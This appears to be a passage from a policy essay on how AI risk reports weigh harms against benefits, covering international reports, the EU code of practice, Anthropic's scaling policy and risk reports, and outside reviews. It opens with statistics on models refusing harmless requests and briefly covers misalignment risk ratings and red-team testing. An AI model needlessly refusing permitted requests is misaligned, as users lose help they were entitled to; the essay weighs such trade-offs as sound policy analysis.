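| Model | Harmful answers per 100 dangerous requests | Refusals per 100 harmless requests that look dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 100 |
| Model A | 2 | 30 |
| Model B | 4 | 3 |
| Answers everything | 100 | 0 |

If people make 100 dangerous requests and 10,000 harmless ones that look dangerous, Model A will give 2 harmful answers and refuse 3,000 harmless requests. Model B will give 4 harmful answers and refuse 300. Choosing A prevents one harmful answer for every 1,350 extra refusals. That is probably worthwhile if the harmful answers would help someone build a weapon, but not if they would only be rude jokes.

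## AI risk assessments that feed policy

A legislator is more likely to read a summary of what AI might do wrong than a table of harmful answers and needless refusals. These summaries are written by scientists, officials or the company that built the model, and only some of them cover benefits. It is often easier to tell whether a summary covers benefits than who is supposed to weigh them against the risks.

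### Two international reports

In 2023, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. The second edition of the resulting *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It covers "emerging risks", those that arise in the most capable general-purpose systems, such as help with making biological weapons. The first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The second edition mentions that AI is already useful in health care, research and education, but none of its three chapters is about these benefits. It makes no policy recommendations, so it can describe the dangers without judging whether they outweigh the benefits.

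The summary of the International AI Safety Report leans slightly towards early action. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait may leave society exposed to serious harm. The dilemma omits the benefits lost by acting early, since even a rule that prevents harm can delay a useful medicine. A legislator who weighed only the two risks in the summary would tend to act too soon.

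Bengio and colleagues name a United Nations panel as a complement to their report, mainly on wider concerns such as human rights and fairness. The UN General Assembly set up the panel in 2025, and its 40 members serve as individuals rather than government representatives. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers opportunities as well as risks and impacts. The panel calls its analysis "balanced" and defines this as evaluating the data without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism.

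Its treatment of benefits is short. Science, health, education and agriculture get about two pages, and the economy gets about one. Security, systems and the environment get about three pages, and human rights, information and democracy get another three. Page counts are a crude measure, since a section on the economy can cover lost jobs as well as growth.

The examples in the panel's summary are more informative. AlphaFold, an AI system, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use the results. Automated chemistry laboratories have discovered materials more than ten times as fast as before. AI may have reduced the work of screening scientific literature by about 60% in some research settings. These figures measure activity, but an official considering a delay needs to know what the activity leads to. If screening literature takes up 5% of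 drug development time, reducing it by 60% shortens the whole process by only 3%. The panel also mentions that radiologists have used AI to detect breast cancer earlier, which is closer to what the official needs, but it gives no figure there for lives saved.

The two reports are less independent than they may look. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also co-chairs the UN panel, and at least two of the report's senior advisers sit on the panel. This overlap should help the reports fit together, but two groups with no members in common would be better at catching each other's mistakes.

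The journalist Maria Ressa, the panel's other co-chair, says in a United Nations press release (2026) that the forces driving AI forward are not the ones that will deliver its benefits. This contradicts Amodei's main reason for talking mostly about risks, which is that markets will deliver most of the benefits. Ressa offers no evidence there, but she has a point about benefits that nobody can sell. If she is right, somebody needs to study how people could get those benefits, in more depth than three pages allow.

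The UN presented the panel's findings to governments in Geneva in July 2026 and plans a full report for 2027. Like Bengio and colleagues, the panel does not prescribe policies, so governments have to weigh the benefits against the risks. The panel points out that many of them lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves.

### Laws and government reports

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the narrow definition of risk, which counts only harm. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those that could spread widely through society. The European Commission's voluntary 2025 code of practice describes how they can do this. Under the code, a company defines levels of risk in advance, mainly by what a model can do, and decides which levels are acceptable. It then adds a safety margin to allow for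 weak tests, improvements to the model after testing and safeguards that might fail. It goes ahead only if the risks are still acceptable with that margin.

Suppose a company will accept a model if no more than 20% of novices can use it to complete a dangerous laboratory task. In the company's tests, 12% succeed. If the company thinks its tests may reveal only half of what the model can do, its safety margin lowers the limit to 10%, and the model fails, however useful it might be in medicine. Benefits can affect the result only through the 20% limit, which the company sets itself under the Commission's supervision.

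In the United States, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, considered both the benefits and the risks of open models, which anyone can download. President Biden had asked the agency to study both. The agency looked at what open release adds to what people can already do with closed models and other technology. If an open model would help 100 people plan an attack, but 90 of them could get the same help elsewhere, releasing it helps 10 more people. Benefits are counted the same way, so medical researchers who could use a different model are also subtracted.

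The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open models at the time or to rule out restricting them later. It advised the government to keep monitoring the risks and be ready to act. Its conclusion about 2024 models is a poor guide to 2026 models, as the agency expected when it asked for monitoring. But its method is still useful because it applied the same comparison to gains and losses.

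After vetoing an AI safety bill, Governor Gavin Newsom called on a group of experts, who wrote the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Its first principle is that policy should balance AI's benefits against its material risks. The experts left most of that balancing to legislators and focused on making more information available, recommending more disclosure by companies, outside testing, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. California then passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Requiring disclosure avoids much of the difficulty of weighing benefits against risks, because a company that has to publish its test results can still release a useful model.

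| Document | What it counts | Who weighs benefits against risks | How people use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Emerging risks | Governments | Background evidence |
| UN panel's preliminary report | Opportunities, risks and impacts | Governments | Shared evidence for international talks |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risks, with a safety margin | Whoever chooses the acceptable level of risk | To decide whether a model may go ahead |
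| US report on open models | Risks and benefits that open release adds | The agency | Advice to the president |
| California report | Benefits and risks, in general terms | State legislators | Preparation for new laws |

### Bias in both directions

The legal scholar Martin Ebers has criticised the EU's AI Act for lacking a proper analysis of risks against benefits. This is partly right, but the Act does take benefits into account in some cases. When the Commission considers adding a use of AI to the Act's list of high-risk systems, it must consider the size and likelihood of the benefits. Before police use live facial recognition to search for a missing person, they must consider how much harm would follow if they didn't use it. National authorities can also allow a high-risk system to be used before it has passed the usual checks, for example to protect lives.

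But these provisions mostly affect how a system is classified, or apply only in special circumstances. A high-risk system faces much the same requirements whether it is unusually valuable or trivial. The code of practice's test for going ahead is based only on risk. Ebers's criticism is therefore stronger for individual decisions than for the law as a whole.

In the United States, the imbalance seems to go the other way. A 2026 study of US state reports on AI found that they discussed benefits more than risks. For government services, the figures were 83% for benefits and 58% for risks. It is hard to argue from these figures that American officials hear only about dangers, but the figures don't show how seriously the reports treated either subject. A report with one sentence about quicker driving licences and ten pages about people wrongly refused unemployment pay would count once for benefits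 and once for risks. The difference also wouldn't be a sign of bias if AI did bring government services more benefits than risks.

Anthropic (2026) made a similar complaint about national politics in an announcement about its safety policy. It wrote that policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety discussions had yet to gain much traction at the federal level. Anthropic was explaining why it had given up a stricter commitment, so it had a reason to emphasise how little help it could expect from the government. The complaint still fits the pattern in the state reports.

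A scientist who exaggerates a risk to correct for other people's optimism can't know who will read her assessment. It might improve the judgment of a state official who has read only about the benefits of AI, but it could also go to people in Brussels who are applying a test that already leaves benefits out.

### From a limit on risk to a verdict on benefits

Anthropic has moved from a policy based on limiting risk to one that requires a judgment on whether the benefits justify the risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the British research centre GovAI, describes the original 2023 policy, in which the company defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and promised to pause development if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic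 harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

Version 3.0 replaced this in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the industry, and it no longer promises to follow those recommendations if its competitors don't. It also has to publish a risk report every three to six months. The newest version on Anthropic's policy page in early December was *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

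For each type of threat, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards. It must then assess the overall risk and explain whether, and why, it believes the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic thinks that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but decides to go ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors', describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

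The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve the report. If the argument about a small contribution plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. The trust is a separate body that can choose some of the company's directors.

### The case for the change

Anthropic mainly argues that catastrophic risk depends on every developer, so one company's restraint can make things worse. Suppose five companies each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a combined chance of about 4.9%. If one stops and its customers and staff move to a less careful rival, whose risk grows to 2.5%, the combined chance rises to about 5.4%. A fixed limit on the first company's own risk would have led it to stop despite this increase.

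The old policy might also have become impossible to follow. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". The company could have defined its future safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it says this would have undermined the policy's intent.

Another argument for the change is that it lets outsiders criticise a company's reason for developing a risky technology. Companies develop such technology because they expect some benefit from it, so publishing only a limit on risk leaves that reason out. Under the new policy, outsiders can at least ask whether the benefits are as large as the company claims and whether anyone else could provide them.

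But every company that considers itself more careful than the others can make the argument about rivals. All five may then carry on, each with a plausible case, although nobody has decided that a 4.9% chance of catastrophe is acceptable. Anthropic seems to recognise this. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. It also promises to delay development as needed if it is clearly ahead and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It thinks the best solution is for independent bodies to judge the safety arguments of all leading developers. Unlike any single company, such a body could decide whether the 4.9% risk is acceptable.

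A verdict on whether benefits justify risks can also leave out the most useful options. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls that people used to ask him whether AI's benefits were worth its risks, as if the chance of disaster were fixed. He thinks this framing was wrong because developers and governments can change the risk. A model's benefits might outweigh its risks now, but releasing it after another two months of testing might still be far better. A good risk report would therefore compare several ways of going ahead with each other and with stopping.

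### How Anthropic has counted its benefits

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first document under the new rules. Anthropic rated all four risks it examined as low or very low, and concluded that its continued development and deployment of AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test".

Anthropic counted only its "differential" benefits, those beyond what the rest of the industry would provide. This is the right comparison, since a patient who could have got the same answer from another company's model gains nothing from Anthropic's. The company's examples include discounts of 70% to 75% for nonprofit organisations and research tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days. It also lists advice to policymakers and safety methods that other developers have adopted. But it never adds these benefits up, even roughly, and it gives its verdict in a single short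 paragraph.

Anthropic says that the benefits matter little while the risks are low, and that it may discuss them in more detail if the risks rise. This reasoning works if the expected loss is close to zero, because almost any benefit would then exceed it. But Anthropic also admits that by building powerful models it may help other developers build them sooner, with weaker safeguards, and that it doesn't know whether this increases or reduces risk overall. If the effect is harmful and large, the expected loss isn't close to zero, and the size of the benefits already matters.

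The verdict also covered the company's activities as a whole, which can hide a bad decision about one model. Suppose a company's work brings a total benefit of 100 and an expected loss of 40, for a net value of 60. One new model accounts for 5 of the benefit and 20 of the loss, so the net value would be 75 without it. The company passes a cost-benefit test either way, but it should not release the model. Version 3.4 of the policy calls for an assessment of each model the report covers, although Anthropic may group similar ones.

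### A company as judge of its own benefits

Anthropic published its next report in August 2026 and again concluded that its work passed the test. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the benefits the company listed, including strong safeguards, support for some safety laws and publishing information about its models. He sees some merit in several of them, but he responds to the conclusion with "They would think that", because in his view the company obviously can't be objective about it.

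The concern applies to every developer, and small errors can lead to the wrong decision. If a model's true benefit is 50 and its expected loss is 64, the company should not go ahead. Overstating the benefit by 20%, to 60, or understating the loss by 20%, to about 51, would not change that decision on its own. But a company that makes both errors compares 60 with 51 and goes ahead. Under a fixed limit on risk, the company can misjudge only one number, the risk. This can happen without dishonesty, since the debaters who came to believe their assigned side had prepared for only 15 minutes.

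METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, has checked some of Anthropic's claims about risk. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but it redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions.

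There is no similar check on the benefits. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers assess whether a risk report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is strong. They also say whether they disagree with any key claims and how the company could reduce the risks further. A reviewer could dispute the benefits as part of this, but nobody has to examine them. Anthropic also seeks reviewers who are experts on dangerous AI capabilities, and they may know little about what a model is worth to a hospital, just as radiation specialists can't judge by themselves whether a country needs a new power station.

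Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives more examples. The World Health Organization's Africa office now uses the company's AI, Claude, to produce its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, which used to take up to a day. People defending computer systems have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws. These are real achievements, but the company chose them, so they have the same limitation as a red team's list of failures. The count of flaws doesn't show how many anybody repaired, or how many an attacker would otherwise have found first.

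Anthropic's admissions about its risks deserve more trust than its claims about its benefits, because the admissions are against its interest. In the August report, the company disclosed that it had failed to run its biological weapons filters on a large body of contractors' conversations. Mowshowitz thought better of Anthropic for publishing so many embarrassing mistakes, even though he thought the mistakes themselves were bad news. If a company put as much effort into finding out where its products had disappointed people, its account of the benefits would be more credible too.

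An economics ministry or a health agency could also make the estimate, or a regulator could pay an independent group to do it. They would know less than the company about what its models can do, so the company would have to give them data. But they could compare the model with competing models without a financial interest in the answer.

### What "could not rule out" means

In 2025, several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because, according to Bengio and colleagues, testing "could not rule out" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This phrase is better read as meaning that the tests failed to show there was no danger, but a legislator may think the tests found one.

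How much the phrase should worry her depends on how often safe models get the same result. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would give novices dangerous help, and that testers would fail to rule out such help for 90% of dangerous models.

| Chance that testers can't rule out danger when the model is safe | Probability that the model is dangerous if they can't rule it out |
|---|---|
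| 10% | 50% |
| 60% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% |

In the last row, she has learned nothing. Anthropic describes something close to this as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now know enough biology to pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its threshold for automated AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like".

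A small experiment may leave open how much an AI model helps novices, and a larger one can narrow the range. Suppose 40 novices try a laboratory task with a model and 40 try it without one, and 10 succeed with the model and 6 without it. The model seems to have raised the success rate by 10 percentage points, from 15% to 25%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 27, so the researchers can't rule out either a large benefit or none. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 4.5 to 15.5 points, and they could rule out both. But Anthropic reports that by the time such a study is finished, more powerful models are available.

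After the smaller experiment, a campaigner could truthfully write that the researchers "could not rule out" serious help to attackers, and a company could just as truthfully write that the same researchers "found no significant evidence" of it. Testing fewer people makes each statement more likely to be true.

If testers can show that a model is unable to help with a weapon, it doesn't matter much whether the company's filters work. When testers write that they "could not rule out" such help, safety may depend on those filters. Constantin (2026) describes a filter failure in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters did not run on conversations between its models and about 50,000 contractors, because somebody had given that traffic a label meant for internal use. The label also turned off the record of suspicious conversations.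 A legislator who reads "could not rule out" should therefore ask how the company checks that its safeguards are running.

She also needs to know what each response would sacrifice. Suppose the model has a 14% chance of being dangerous, as in the middle row of the table, and a dangerous model would cause an expected loss of 1,000. If a filter would prevent that loss and sacrifice only 20, she should require it, because it is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 2%. If no filter works and she can only ban the model, a ban is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above the model's benefit divided by 1,000. She should therefore allow the model if its benefit is 300, which puts the threshold at 30%, and ban it if its benefit is 100, which puts the threshold at 10%. The companies' choice to add safeguards was easier to justify than a ban would have been, because it didn't require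 a good estimate of the benefits.

### What a downside-only report should disclose

A legislator can safely use a report by someone who studies only what can go wrong, but has to correct for how the evidence was selected, work out how common the problem is, decide how cautious to be, and compare the danger with the benefits. The report should therefore include the information the legislator needs for each of these tasks.

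1. How she chose what to look for and which findings to include.
2. How many trials she ran, including those in which nothing went wrong.
3. Her best estimate of the risk and, separately, any margin she added for caution.
4. Who is assessing the benefits, or that nobody is.

For the first, a list of the most alarming results isn't enough, even if every result is accurate. The EU's code of practice helps by asking companies to give the Commission at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see what an ordinary result looks like beside the ones the company found interesting. An author should also say if she stopped testing after finding a failure.

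Anthropic's review of the unfiltered conversations shows why the number of trials matters. Constantin reports that the company used an AI model to search about 133 million exchanges for harmful biological content, and that the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. This makes the total much less worrying, but a reader should also ask how many dangerous conversations the search missed. If it found only half of them, there may be about as many again that nobody has seen.

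The August report also shows how combining an estimate and a margin in one figure can mislead readers. Anthropic rated the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", after rating it "very low" in February. Newspapers reported that the risk had increased. But according to Mowshowitz, the company's argument still led to "very low", and it chose the higher rating out of caution because it had become less certain. A legislator might respond differently to new evidence of danger than to new doubts about the old evidence. If Anthropic's summary had given both the estimate and the more cautious rating, she could have seen which one had changed. When nobody can estimate a risk well, the author can give a range and explain what evidence would narrow it.

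An author who doesn't know who is assessing the benefits should say so, because readers may otherwise assume that the benefits are small or that another department is dealing with them. Bengio and colleagues partly did this by stating that they focus on risks and naming a UN panel with a wider remit. The panel had not yet published anything, so they could not say how thoroughly it would cover the benefits.

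A complete disclosure could fit in one paragraph. A red team might write that it tried 40 kinds of attack because they had worked on earlier models, and that 6 of its 2,000 attempts succeeded. It might estimate the expected harm at $2 million a year and advise the company to plan for $6 million because real attackers could be more skilled. It would add that it had not studied the benefits, and that the health ministry expected to publish an estimate of them in the spring.

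A detailed account of how testers chose their attacks may be too dangerous to publish, since it could help someone repeat them. The author can give those details to a regulator in private and tell the public that she has left something out. Since July, Anthropic's policy has required the company to note each redaction it makes in a public risk report. The number of trials and the name of whoever is assessing the benefits would rarely help an attacker, so there is seldom a good reason to keep them secret.

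If nobody is assessing the benefits, a legislator doesn't need to wait for a study of them before she requires a cheap filter. Before she votes for a ban, she should ask for that study, unless the danger is so great that no plausible benefit could change her vote.
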